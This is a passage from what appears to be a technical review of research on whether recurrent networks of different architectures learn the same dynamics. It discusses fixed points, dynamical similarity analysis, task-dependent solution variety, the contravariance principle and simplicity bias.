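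If different architectures share a solution for storing a graded quantity, it is more likely to be the slow manifold than the fixed points, because the fixed points depend on tiny differences in the weights that the task barely constrains. For the flip-flop task, the fixed points are the better candidate. The attractors are the memories themselves, and attractors and saddles with no eigenvalue of size 1 survive small changes in the weights. On the sine task, the architectures share the loop.

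A manifold is slow only relative to a time span. A ring whose states barely drift over 256 steps may lose the angle over 10,000, so a claim that two networks share a slow manifold should specify the duration over which they do. Slowness alone is also too weak a criterion, as the example with gates at 0.999 showed. The manifold must also attract nearby states.

### Comparing the dynamics directly

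Researchers can also compare how the activity evolves without finding fixed points. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to do this.

1. Record the states while the network runs, and join each state to a number of earlier ones to form a longer vector.
2. Reduce these vectors to their r most important directions.
3. Find the r × r matrix A that best predicts each reduced vector from the one before it.

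The distance between two networks with matrices A and B is then

d(A, B) = min_C ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix in the same way as in the CKA formula. The longer vectors are there because a nonlinear system can behave linearly when we describe it with enough measurements. This idea goes back to Bernard Koopman, and the matrix A approximates what mathematicians call the Koopman operator.

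Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of 50 units on the flip-flop task, using the same four architectures and two activation functions as the 2019 study. When they compared the networks' average trajectories by Procrustes alignment, the networks clustered by architecture. When they used DSA, networks of different architectures mixed together, most distances were close to zero, and a classifier identified the architecture from the distances little better than chance. On the sine task, a GRU and a vanilla network were also highly similar under DSA, although their geometry differed.

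This supports the 2019 conclusion with a method that doesn't rely on fixed points or discard networks that have an unusual number of them. However, Ostrow and colleagues assumed the 2019 result was correct and used it to validate DSA, so treating the low distances as fully independent evidence that the architectures agree would be circular.

Better evidence that DSA can detect real differences comes from a test on three kinds of noisy system, which had two attractors, a line attractor or a single stable point. The inputs were chosen so that the average trajectories were indistinguishable, and DSA still separated the three kinds almost perfectly. In another test, a line attractor was gradually closed into a ring, and the DSA distance from the original line stayed near zero until the ring was nearly complete.

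DSA in effect responds to speed, which is what matters over a task of limited length. But topologically conjugate systems can run at different speeds, so DSA does not measure how close two systems are to being conjugate, although it is often described that way. In one dimension, for example, the ungated one-bit network multiplies displacements near its memories by 0.17 and the gated version by 0.92. These dynamics are conjugate, yet their single-entry matrices differ by 0.75. Perfect storage and the leaky rule 0.999h are not conjugate, yet their matrices differ by only 0.001.

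*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) makes a more general objection. If φ relates two systems, it also determines how every measurement on one translates to the other, and this translation is usually not a rotation. DSA can therefore miss a conjugacy. It can also find a match that no φ could produce. For example, two systems might each shift endless sequences of symbols by one place, one using two symbols and the other three. Their Koopman operators are identical up to a generalised rotation. But their only fixed points are the constant sequences, so one system has two fixed points and the other has three, and no φ can relate them.

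Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, searches over a family of candidate maps φ and allows only the translations that these maps produce. In one test they described the same simple systems with two different sets of mathematical functions, which should not affect a comparison of the dynamics. The new method's distances correlated with the reference distances at 0.98, compared with 0.67 for DSA's. But in every experiment the candidate family contained the right answer, and the systems had one variable. Nobody knows a suitable family for comparing a GRU with 128 units to a vanilla network with 64, so we cannot yet use the new method to check whether the agreement on the flip-flop task is real.

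*Dynamical Archetype Analysis* (Ságodi and Park, 2025) relaxes conjugacy instead of enforcing it. It compares each system with a library of ideal ones, such as a ring attractor. The method fits a smooth φ, then measures the remaining mismatch between trajectories over the duration of a task and, separately, how much φ distorts the space. A slow ring with eight stable points can then count as a near match to a perfect ring. Ságodi and Park object that DSA's reduction to a limited number of directions can hide limit cycles or multiple attractors. This concern is reasonable because a linear rule with a finite matrix cannot have exactly two attractors. But DSA did separate the systems with two attractors in the test by Ostrow and colleagues, so the reduction does not always lose the difference.

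Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, train a neural network to find a smooth φ that matches the directions in which two systems move. Their method ignores speed, so it treats systems as equivalent if they follow the same paths. In continuous time, a gate that all units share changes only the speed of the flow. The method would therefore treat a UGRNN with such a gate as equivalent to the vanilla network with the same candidate weights, while DSA would give a distance that grows as the gate approaches 1. The method also needs the networks' equations, so unlike DSA it cannot be applied directly to recordings.

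*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) keeps DSA's distance but speeds up the search for C and chooses r automatically, which makes it easier to compare large populations of networks. It does not account for the input, however. In the flip-flop experiment, every network received the same 64 sequences of pulses and had to produce the same outputs, so some of the similarity in their activity may have come from the pulses rather than the networks' own dynamics. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version of DSA that estimates the effect of the input separately from the internal dynamics. Applying it to the flip-flop networks would show how much of their similarity remains once the effect of the shared pulses is removed.

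## Does the pattern hold on other tasks?

Turner and colleagues chose tasks that leave more room for different strategies than the three in the 2019 study. They trained hundreds of networks with the same architecture and training settings on each task, and the networks reached similar errors through qualitatively different dynamics. They call these results "superficially opposite" to those of the 2019 study and suggest that the results differ because they chose different tasks and also tested their networks on inputs outside the training range.

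### Why even two units can have several solutions

Their smallest example is the two-unit network that learned a stable fixed point, a limit cycle or a decaying transient, depending on its random starting weights. Because this network has only four weights, the researchers could map where these solutions lie. A plane through one example of each kind accounted for 94% of the variance in weights across all the solutions. Some solutions form a continuous band on this plane, and others lie on separate islands. Even the continuous band crosses a bifurcation, a boundary at which fixed points or cycles appear, vanish or change stability.

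Turner and colleagues trace the islands to a simpler linear version, in which the rule h_t = W h_{t-1} must take (1, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps. Let the rows of W be (p, q) and (r, s). After two steps the state is (p² + qr, r(p + s)), so the network solves the task exactly when

p² + qr = 0 and r(p + s) = 1

We can choose any p and any r except zero, and these equations then fix q and s. Since r cannot be zero, the solutions with positive r and those with negative r form two sheets, and no path of perfect solutions connects them. Within a sheet, the eigenvalues of W add up to 1/r and multiply to p/r, so they can vary widely. Here are three points on the sheet with positive r.

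| p | r | Eigenvalues | What the state does after reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | Size 1, angle 45 degrees | Goes round a closed loop every 8 steps |
| 0.14 | 1.43 | 0.5 and 0.2 | Decays to zero |
| 1 | 0.5 | Size 1.41, angle 45 degrees | Spirals outwards |

All three networks have zero error, so training does not favor one over another. The solution a network reaches therefore depends largely on its initial weights.

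The activation function also affected which solutions appeared. When Turner and colleagues replaced tanh with the rectifier in the original version of the task, no network learned a limit cycle, but some learned trajectories that passed the target and then grew without limit.

### Timing and comparison tasks

The larger experiments used three tasks from neuroscience. In interval reproduction, the network receives a Ready pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a Set pulse. It must then wait the same number of steps and produce a Go pulse. In delayed discrimination, two pulses of different heights arrive up to 24 steps apart, and the network must report which was higher. In interval discrimination, it must report which of two waiting times of 10 to 30 steps was longer. For each task, Turner and colleagues trained 400 vanilla tanh networks with 20 to 50 units.

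Two of the interval-reproduction networks use very different strategies. In one, the state follows a nearly circular path after the Ready pulse until the Set pulse sends it to a different region, from which it travels towards the Go output. If the Set pulse never comes, the state keeps circling in a limit cycle. Intervals of 30 steps and of one full lap plus 30 steps therefore leave the state in about the same place, so the network must respond to both in the same way.

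The other network uses a single path for both intervals. The Ready pulse starts the state along this path, which leads to Go, and the Set pulse moves the state back to an earlier point on it. If the Set pulse comes too late, the network produces Go without it. Both networks reproduce intervals of 20 to 50 steps correctly, and their outputs differ only outside that range.

Networks trained on delayed discrimination differed in a similar way. One network stored the height of the first pulse in slow points. Another stored it in limit cycles, with a different cycle for each height. Because the delay varied in training, the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle, but the network still answered correctly. With higher pulses and longer delays than in training, this network's output began to oscillate.

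### Reducing a network to a graph

These strategies depend mostly on states that keep moving, so a list of fixed points would describe them poorly. Turner and colleagues instead built a directed graph for each network.

1. Run the network without input from a chosen starting state and record the path.
2. Apply the task's inputs at states where the task allows them. In interval reproduction, for example, each run gets one Ready pulse and one Set pulse. After each input, run the network until the state enters a cycle or almost stops.
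3. Merge paths that converge.
4. Simplify the graph with a list of rules, each of which combines up to four neighbouring nodes when this does not lose information about the computation.

For step 3, they need a standard for when two paths have converged. They use the score

2 ‖h₁ − h₂‖ / (v₁ + v₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are states on the two paths, and v₁ and v₂ are the distances these states move in one step. For example, two states that are 0.01 apart and move by 0.05 per step score 0.2. Low scores over a stretch of both paths mean that the paths have merged.

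In the finished graph, each node represents a region of states with the same output and the same input-dependent past and future. Each arrow represents either an input or the passage of time. For the network whose state circles after the Ready pulse, the limit cycle appears as an arrow from a node back to itself.

The graphs leave out durations, so they cannot show whether Go comes after the right number of steps. They also depend on the merging threshold and the simplification rules, and a lower threshold generally preserves more detail. The number of solution types therefore depends partly on the method. With Turner and colleagues' settings, a few types covered most of the networks.

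| Task | Number of common types | Share of the 400 networks they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | 4 | 93% |
| Interval discrimination | 4 | 88% |
| Delayed discrimination | 8 | 69% |

How often two networks agree depends on how evenly the networks divide among the types. If the four common types on interval reproduction were equally frequent, two networks chosen at random would share a type about 22% of the time. On delayed discrimination, with eight equally frequent types, they would do so about 6% of the time. An uneven split would raise both numbers, but they would still be far from the 2019 result on the flip-flop task, where more than 90% of the networks had the same number of fixed points.

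Some of this variety would not show up in ordinary trials. Turner and colleagues measured features of each network's activity on the training intervals, such as the curvature and speed of its paths, and trained a classifier that predicted the network's type from them better than chance. But on interval reproduction, the classifier often confused two types that behave similarly during the training intervals and differ only in what happens after the Go pulse. Whether these are two solutions or one depends on whether we count behaviour that the task never tests.

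### GRUs and LSTMs on the same task

Turner and colleagues also trained GRUs and LSTMs on interval reproduction. In each, the five most common types covered 87% of the networks. Some types occurred in vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs, but at different frequencies. The main text reports that the most common type among the GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks, but a figure caption describes it as rare among them. This discrepancy hardly matters, because even zero cases out of 400 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

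This is a kind of difference in dynamics between architectures that the 2019 study did not find on any of its tasks. It also shows that the solutions of two architectures can partly overlap. If we had compared one GRU with one vanilla network, we could have found the same solution or two different ones, depending on the seeds. The experiment does not show whether vanilla networks cannot implement the type GRUs learn most often or just rarely reach it in training. It also covers only one of the three tasks.

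### Does an output at every step leave less room?

Turner and colleagues do not know why some tasks allow several solutions and others do not. They conjecture that the 2019 tasks allow less variety because they require an informative output at every step, whereas the timing and comparison tasks require one only at the end of the trial. In the flip-flop task, for example, the three outputs must show the three bits throughout, so the state must always hold the bits in a form that the readout can use. In delayed discrimination, the output stays at zero during the delay, so the network can store the first pulse in any form, even a rotating one, as long as it can still compare the two pulses.

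As a check, Turner and colleagues trained vanilla networks on context-dependent integration with the 2019 protocol. All the networks formed an approximate line attractor. They then tested the networks with five unusual inputs that each summed to zero, so a perfect integrator would end at zero. Errors on these inputs varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error, but the differences were only of degree.

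Networks with the same line attractor can differ in this way. Suppose, for example, that the input is +1 for ten steps and then −1 for ten steps. An integrator whose slowest eigenvalue is 0.99 ends at −0.91, because the earlier inputs have decayed more than the later ones. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, it ends at −0.10. Both integrators have a single slow direction, and we would describe both as line attractors.

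Turner and colleagues also measured five properties of the dynamics around the line, such as the size of the second-largest eigenvalue and how closely the input weights align with the line. These correlated only weakly with one another and with the errors on the unusual inputs, so the networks differed in several independent ways. Longer training reduced the spread in those errors but did not remove it.

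This check helps separate the two explanations Turner and colleagues offer for the disagreement with the 2019 study. Unusual inputs did not reveal qualitative differences on the integration task, so the choice of tasks probably matters more.

### Adding up the words of a review

Judging whether a review is favourable is a useful test of the conjecture, because the network answers only once, after reading the text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* covers vanilla networks, UGRNNs, GRUs and LSTMs, each trained on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, the researchers analysed the network that did best on validation data.

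The most detailed example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its states, and the search found about 500 slow points arranged along a curve. Favourable words moved the state one way along this curve, unfavourable words moved it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it, so its position represented a running total of the evidence.

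The eigenvalues show how long this total lasts. A displacement in the slowest direction took about 1,000 words to shrink to 37% of its size, and one in either of the next two directions took about 100. Over an average Yelp review of 175 words, a displacement would keep about 84% of its size in the slowest direction and about 17% in either of the other two. So the slowest direction did most of the long-term storage, and the other two contributed a little.

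The researchers found the same arrangement in all the other pairings except the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. For comparison, they also trained a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a review but ignores their order. The table gives the test accuracy of each model.

| Dataset | Bag of words | Vanilla | UGRNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
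| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

Only five of the twelve networks did better than the bag-of-words model, and none did so on IMDB. A network that moves along a line in response to each word is in effect adding up word scores, as the bag-of-words model does. The architectures may have agreed because this simple method achieves nearly all the accuracy available, at least on IMDB. The study also analysed only the best network for each pairing, so it doesn't show how much networks vary between seeds, which is where Turner and colleagues found most of their variety.

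### What happens off the line

On Yelp, the three gated networks were about two percentage points better than the bag-of-words model, so they must do more than add up word scores. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* tests a GRU on test reviews with their words shuffled. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to near the bag-of-words level, so its advantage came from word order.

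The researchers first trained networks on an artificial language in which "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. These networks also had a line attractor. Modifiers such as "not" pushed the state sideways off the line, to a place where later words had a different effect. After "not", for example, "good" moved the state in the unfavourable direction. The state stayed off the line for as long as the modifier applied.

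To look for the same mechanism in the GRU trained on Yelp, the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" had especially large effects. Each of these words pushed the state off the line, and the state returned over the next 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variance among the states that modifiers produced, with negations on one side and words of emphasis on the other. When the researchers added similar modifier effects to bag-of-words models, the models recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage over the original versions.

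Comparing architectures by their slow points or their directions of greatest variance would miss this mechanism. The sideways movements do not show up in the two directions that account for most of the variance in the GRU's states, and the slow points lie on the line.

The follow-up covers only GRUs, so we don't know whether LSTMs and UGRNNs handle "not" in the same way. The vanilla network trained on Yelp was slightly less accurate than the bag-of-words model, which suggests that it made little use of word order. The architectures thus share a line attractor, which a much simpler model can imitate, but the evidence doesn't show whether the gated networks also share the mechanism that gives them their advantage.

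### Triangles, planes and cubes

Binary sentiment classification needs one running total of evidence. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, studied text classification with more classes. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs on news articles, encyclopedia entries, star ratings and emotion labels, and on artificial languages that imitate these tasks. In each case, the networks accumulated evidence on a low-dimensional set of slow points whose shape depended on the data.

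| Type of task | What the network must track | Shape of the slow points |
|---|---|---|
| N classes that exclude one another, such as news topics | N − 1 relative scores | A triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four |
| Star ratings with three or five levels | Roughly, how favourable and how intense the words are | A flat sheet |
| N independent labels, such as emotions | N separate scores | A square for two labels, a cube for three |

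A network that sorts text into three classes needs to track only two numbers, because the softmax function that turns its three output scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between them. Scores of (5, 2, 1) and (7, 4, 3), for example, give the same probabilities. If the network treats the three classes equally, the slow points form an equilateral triangle, and a word such as "football" pushes the state towards the corner for sports. In artificial languages with N classes, for N up to ten, N − 1 directions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in the states.

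Networks trained to predict star ratings from reviews learned a flat sheet, although a single line from one star to five might seem enough for ordered ratings. On the sheet, "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of a weaker word such as "poor". Aitken and colleagues found that an artificial language whose words differed only in favourability did not reproduce the dynamics of networks trained on real reviews. A language with separate scores for favourability and intensity reproduced those dynamics well.

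They could also predict the number of dimensions from the data alone. They counted how often each word occurs in texts of each class and then found how many directions account for most of the variation in these counts. For both the three-class news task and the star ratings, the prediction was two dimensions, the same as in the networks.

This is probably the best evidence for universality on realistic data. When the data changed, the solution changed in a predictable way, and the researchers report the same qualitative features in all three architectures. In the LSTMs, the number of slow directions matched the dimension of the shape (two for three classes and three for four), and nearly all the other directions decayed within a few words. The slow points therefore attract nearby states and are not just caused by gates that slow everything down. In contrast, the gated integrators in the 2019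 study had many eigenvalues near 1, and it is unclear why the two studies differ.

However, Aitken and colleagues did not include vanilla networks, the only architecture that showed an exception to the pattern in the earlier sentiment study, and they compared architectures only qualitatively. The dimension also depends on regularisation as well as the data, since strong L2 regularisation could reduce it and weak regularisation could increase it.

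The text classifiers are also a problem for the conjecture that networks agree because they must produce an output at every step. They answer only after the last word, yet they all accumulate evidence in the same way. This may be because texts vary in length, so the state should be ready for the readout after almost any word. Networks might then agree when their state must always be convertible into an answer, whether or not they have to give one. This modified conjecture still allows variety in delayed discrimination, where there is no answer to give until the second pulse arrives.

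### Predicting a walk on a grid

On some tasks, even the geometry hardly differs between gated architectures. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* describes networks that read the moves of a random walker on a square grid and predict the next move. The walker takes 20 steps and must finish at a specified point. In one version of the task, that point is the start; in another, it is one of two points on either side of the start; and in the third, obstacles block some of the squares.

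The best prediction depends only on the walker's position and the number of steps remaining. For example, if the walker in the first version is two squares to the right of the start after six moves, with 14 remaining, its next move has a 33% chance of being left, 24% each for up and down, and 18% for right. These probabilities are the same for every six-move route to that square, so a network does not need to store the route.

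Nearly all of the study's 60 LSTMs and GRUs came close to the best possible predictions, although the smallest networks did slightly worse on the version with obstacles.

The high CKA scores between these networks are weaker evidence than they might seem, partly because the researchers first averaged each network's states over all routes to the same position at the same time. This removes any differences in how the networks respond to the route itself. High scores are also compatible with the clusters in the 2019 study, because a map of distances spreads out even small differences. The grid study has one network per configuration, so it cannot show whether the small differences between LSTMs and GRUs are larger than those between seeds.

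The geometry did differ between recurrent networks and transformers, which process a whole sequence in parallel instead of carrying a state from step to step. The transformers predicted equally well, but their CKA scores with the recurrent networks were about 0.5 to 0.7 on the first two versions and lower on the third. Just after the transformers' first attention step, which combines information from earlier moves, three quantities accounted for 86% to 99% of the variance in activity: the walker's two coordinates, each divided by the number of steps so far, and the logarithm of the number of steps. The same quantities accounted for 48% to 79% in the recurrent networks. The differences between LSTMs and GRUs were small compared with the difference between either of them and transformers.

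In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained five architectures on working-memory tasks. Using images instead of symbols affected how human-like the networks' errors were more than the choice of architecture did. However, they compared internal dynamics only among LSTMs.

### Switching rhythms in different ways

Networks with the same architecture can also differ from each other more than an LSTM and a GRU do on the grid task. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants*, trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Each network had 100 tanh units, and each unit blended its old value with its new input in a proportion learned in training. The proportion acts like an update gate that differs between units but stays fixed during a trial.

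The networks had to produce one of four rhythms, with frequencies of 4–7, 8–13, 14–29 or 30–50 cycles per second. A brief pulse indicated which rhythm to produce, and the network then had to sustain that rhythm for several seconds without input. The output was the unweighted average of all the units. The training objective depended only on the share of the output's power that fell in the correct frequency band.

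Yamaguti and Nakamura describe three mechanisms for switching, one of which is that different units take over. The slowest rhythm involved most of the units, while the two fastest depended on a small group of units that respond quickly. Freezing the fastest tenth of the units at their average activity almost completely removed both fast rhythms. Freezing the slowest tenth left the fastest rhythm with 96% of its power in the median network.

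In other cases, the same units remain active but their average activity shifts, which moves the state near a different unstable fixed point. In one network, the eigenvalues at two such points corresponded to 27.7 and 34.4 cycles per second. When the network ran freely from states near these points, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 cycles per second, respectively. This resembles the solution to the sine task, except that here several rhythms must coexist without a constant input to select one.

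In the third mechanism, cancellation, the units keep oscillating at the old frequency but out of step with one another, so their oscillations cancel in the average. When switching from the second rhythm to the third, 13 of the 20 networks used cancellation, while the other 7 suppressed the old oscillation in the units themselves. In one of the 13, the old oscillation became almost twice as strong in the average unit but nearly disappeared from the output.

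In most networks, the pattern of units that produced the slowest rhythm had little in common with the patterns for the other three. The overlap between the patterns for the two fastest rhythms varied much more across seeds, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.92.

This result does not fit the conjecture about outputs either, because the networks found different solutions even though the output must carry the rhythm throughout the trial. The solutions could probably differ because the objective specified a frequency band but not a waveform. Cancellation is possible because the output is an average, and many patterns of activity have the same average.

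It is unclear whether the two groups of networks would also differ in their fixed-point topology, because Yamaguti and Nakamura compared the fixed points of different rhythms in only one network. A comparison based on output frequency could be misleading for networks that use cancellation. Suppose one unit follows sin φ + 0.5 sin 2φ and another follows −sin φ + 0.5 sin 2φ. Their average, 0.5 sin 2φ, oscillates twice for every cycle of the units. If the state circles a fixed point once per cycle, the eigenvalues there could correspond to half the output frequency. In a network that uses suppression, they could match the output frequency, even though both networks produce the same rhythm.

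## Does the task or the training produce the agreement?

On some tasks nearly all networks find the same kind of solution, while on others networks that differ only in their random seeds find several. Networks may agree because the task has only one workable solution. Alternatively, many solutions may work, but gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, keeps arriving at the same one. The 2019 study trained all its architectures by gradient descent, so either explanation could account for the agreement it found.

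If the task forces a solution, networks trained on a different objective should still have it, and so should an animal that does the task well. If the solution only reflects a bias of the training method, changing the objective may be enough to remove it.

### Harder tasks leave less room

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a general version of the first explanation, the contravariance principle, for comparing neural networks with brains. Under this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that succeed at a hard task are more likely to be alike. The principle is close to a tautology if "task A is harder than task B" means that every system that can do A can also do B, because the solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B.

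Suppose a network must remember a number over a delay, using a single unit that multiplies the number by a factor a at every step. The readout needs at least a quarter of the original signal to overcome noise. For a delay of 10 steps, any a between 0.87 and 1 works. For 100 steps a must be at least 0.986, and for 1,000 steps at least 0.9986. A range of values works at any delay, but the range narrows as the delay grows, so the solutions become more alike.

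*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* tests whether this matters for the tasks that researchers actually use. The study trained 3,400 vanilla tanh networks, 50 from different random seeds in each of 68 conditions. The tasks were the flip-flop, sine generation, delayed discrimination and path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its speed and direction. The researchers stopped training soon after the error fell below a threshold for the task, so the networks in each comparison performed about equally well. They then measured the spread of solutions in three ways.

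- **Dynamics:** the average distance between pairs of networks under dynamical similarity analysis (DSA).
- **Weights:** the distance between two recurrent weight matrices after the best renumbering of the units, min_P ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖, where P ranges over all renumberings.
- **Behaviour:** the standard deviation of the networks' errors on trials twice as long as in training, or with twice the delay for delayed discrimination.

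| What the researchers increased | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Network size | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Regularisation | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Only the first row concerns the task. The factors in the other three rows concern the network or its training, and they also changed how much the networks agreed.

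The researchers made the tasks more complex by adding independent channels, going from 3 bits to 32 in the flip-flop task, and by lengthening the delay in delayed discrimination. They also required some networks on the discrimination task to report the size of the difference between the two pulses as well as its sign. Those networks developed additional line attractors, and their dynamics became more alike.

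The result for added channels is less clear than it looks because adding channels also adds pulses, and shared pulses can make networks look alike under DSA. In this version of the flip-flop task, each channel has a 30% chance of a flip at every step, so about 66% of steps have at least one pulse with 3 channels, and practically all do with 32. Longer delays add steps without a pulse but also made the dynamics more alike, so the delay experiment is better evidence for the principle.

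The other reason is that the scale of the DSA distance may depend on the task. The researchers measured a baseline by comparing two halves of a single network's activity. On the flip-flop task, this baseline fell from 0.011 to 0.013 with the fewest channels to 0.006 to 0.009 with the most, and it fell on the other three tasks too. Part of the fall in the distance between networks could therefore be a change of scale. Distances between networks were still about ten times the baseline on average, so even the harder tasks did not make the dynamics identical.

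### Why the weights can move apart

Harder tasks can have fewer solutions and yet produce more varied weights, because the solutions that remain can be further apart on average. Suppose the solutions to an easy task are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a harder task leaves only 0 and 10. The number of solutions falls from eleven to two, while the average distance between two different solutions rises from 4 to 10.

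The researchers suggest that solutions to harder tasks lie further apart in weight space, and that networks also move further from their random starting weights to reach them. They measured the second effect directly, and the weights did change more on more complex tasks. But the distance measure grows with the size of the weights, so doubling every weight in two networks doubles the distance between them. It also counts some differences that don't affect a network's behavior, since it allows for renumbering units but not for reversing the sign of a tanh unit's connections. The rise in the table is therefore weaker evidence of different wiring than it appears.

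The fall in weight distance with network size has a similar problem. To compare networks of different sizes, the researchers divided the distance by the number of recurrent weights, which grows with the square of the number of units. The total distance between two unrelated random matrices grows much more slowly, so the score for untrained networks with independent random weights would fall by about half or more between 64 and 256 units. A lower score for larger networks therefore does not by itself show that training led them to similar weights. The corresponding result for dynamics does not depend on this division.

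### What training contributes

The feature-learning row of the table compares two ways of solving a task. In lazy learning, a network keeps its internal weights close to their random starting values and relies on the features those weights already provide. In feature learning, it reshapes its internal activity to suit the task. The researchers controlled the balance between lazy and feature learning by dividing the network's output by a constant γ. With a large γ, the network must change its internal activity more to produce the same output.

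Lazy networks differed more from one another in their dynamics, presumably because each kept more of its random initialization. Feature learning made the dynamics more alike, but on three of the four tasks, the networks' errors on trials longer than those used in training became larger and more varied. The researchers suspect that the networks overfit the training conditions.

Network size matters partly because wider networks tend to be lazier under ordinary training. When the researchers scaled the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning roughly constant across sizes, larger networks had more similar dynamics. Under the ordinary scaling, the widest networks trained on the flip-flop task became lazier and their dynamics varied more.

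The regularisation results bear most directly on whether the task or the training produces the agreement. A penalty favouring recurrent weights that act along only a few directions and a penalty favouring many zero weights each made the dynamics more alike on all four tasks. A penalty on weights does not change the task, so it could have had this effect only if the task allowed more than one solution.

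A plain-language summary of *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy* recommends larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks to researchers who want to find shared mechanisms. This is sensible for obtaining consistent models, but it risks circularity. If a mechanism is common only because of a penalty, its frequency reflects the penalty, and we have no particular reason to expect the mechanism in a brain.

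The study also provides limited evidence about architectures. The main experiments used only vanilla networks, and the researchers tested gated networks only by training GRUs on sine tasks with one to three channels. Like the vanilla networks, the GRUs had more similar dynamics and more varied weights on harder versions of the task, but the researchers did not measure the distance between GRUs and vanilla networks. Geometry did not follow the same pattern as dynamics. When the researchers compared states by SVCCA, the spread did not change consistently with the four factors, so a harder task can make networks' states evolve more similarly without making the arrangement of those states more similar.

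### A theorem for networks with nothing to spare

The contravariance principle was informal until Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of it for networks that process an input through a series of layers. They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant turns one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match apart from their order and a rescaling.

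The first theorem is about two networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. Between those layers each network applies a nonlinear function, such as the rectifier, to every unit separately. The rectifier puts a kink in a unit's response at zero, and a linear map between the networks can't remove that kink. So if the units did not match before the nonlinearity, the layers after it would not match either. The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of matching units:

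matching share ≥ m / d

The first network's layer has d units, and m is the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity a network must use to do the task. If a task needs at least 80 such units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of the units must match. A second set of theorems shows that, for sufficiently minimal networks on sufficiently hard tasks, a linear match at the last layer implies a linear match at every earlier layer.

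Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable" when tasks are hard enough. The recurrent networks in this literature are far from meeting the conditions for this. Three unconnected units can do the 3-bit flip-flop, yet researchers usually train networks with 64 units or more. If the same bound held for recurrent networks, the guaranteed match for a 128-unit network on this task would be at most 3/128, or about 2%. The theorem also assumes that both networks have the same nonlinearity, so it does not cover comparisons between tanh and rectifier networks, or between a GRU and a vanilla network. It supports the idea that hard tasks can force agreement, but it can't explain the agreement on easy ones.

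### Penalising the usual solution

If easy tasks do not force networks to reach the same solution, training must favor some solutions over others. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Trained networks tend to use as few fixed points, cycles and other low-dimensional structures as the task allows, and to reuse them where possible. Dynamic collapse occurs when the bias is strong enough to bring networks with different random seeds to effectively the same solution.

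*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* tests how much of the agreement depends on this bias. The researchers trained tanh networks on three tasks: context-dependent integration, the 3-bit flip-flop, and remembering an angle over a delay. For each task, they trained ten standard networks at each of four scales of initial weights. They then trained another network with an extra term in its objective that penalised it for resembling a standard one:

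L' = L + λ S(X, Y)

S(X, Y) = 1 − min_M ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

L is the ordinary task error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. X is a table of the new network's activity, Y is the corresponding table for the standard network, and M is the matrix that best predicts Y from X. S is close to 1 if the standard network's activity can be reconstructed from the new network's activity, and 0 if none of it can. Before computing S, the researchers removed the part of each network's activity that drives the output, because two networks that give the same answers must share that part.

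The researchers penalised the new network for how well its activity predicted the standard network's, because penalising the reverse prediction can miss a copied solution. Suppose the standard network stores a bit on one unit, and the new network copies that unit and adds 99 others with unrelated activity of the same size. The standard network's activity can predict only 1% of the new network's, so a penalty in that direction would barely penalise the copy. The new network's activity, however, can fully reconstruct the standard network's. The researchers then trained a second new network with penalties for resembling both of the earlier ones.

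| Task | Standard networks | Penalised networks | Conditions in which a penalised network did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | A line attractor in each context | Oscillations whose shape differs between contexts | Strong noise (second network) |
| Flip-flop | Eight attractors joined by saddles | Oscillations driven by unstable fixed points | Strong noise (second network) |
| Angle memory | A ring attractor | Rotating activity, in which the direction that encodes the angle also rotates | Strong noise combined with a long memory period (first network) |

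The standard networks learned the usual attractors at every scale of initial weights, and a linear map could predict the activity of one from another almost perfectly. The penalised networks differed from them much more than they differed from each other, as measured by both linear prediction and DSA.

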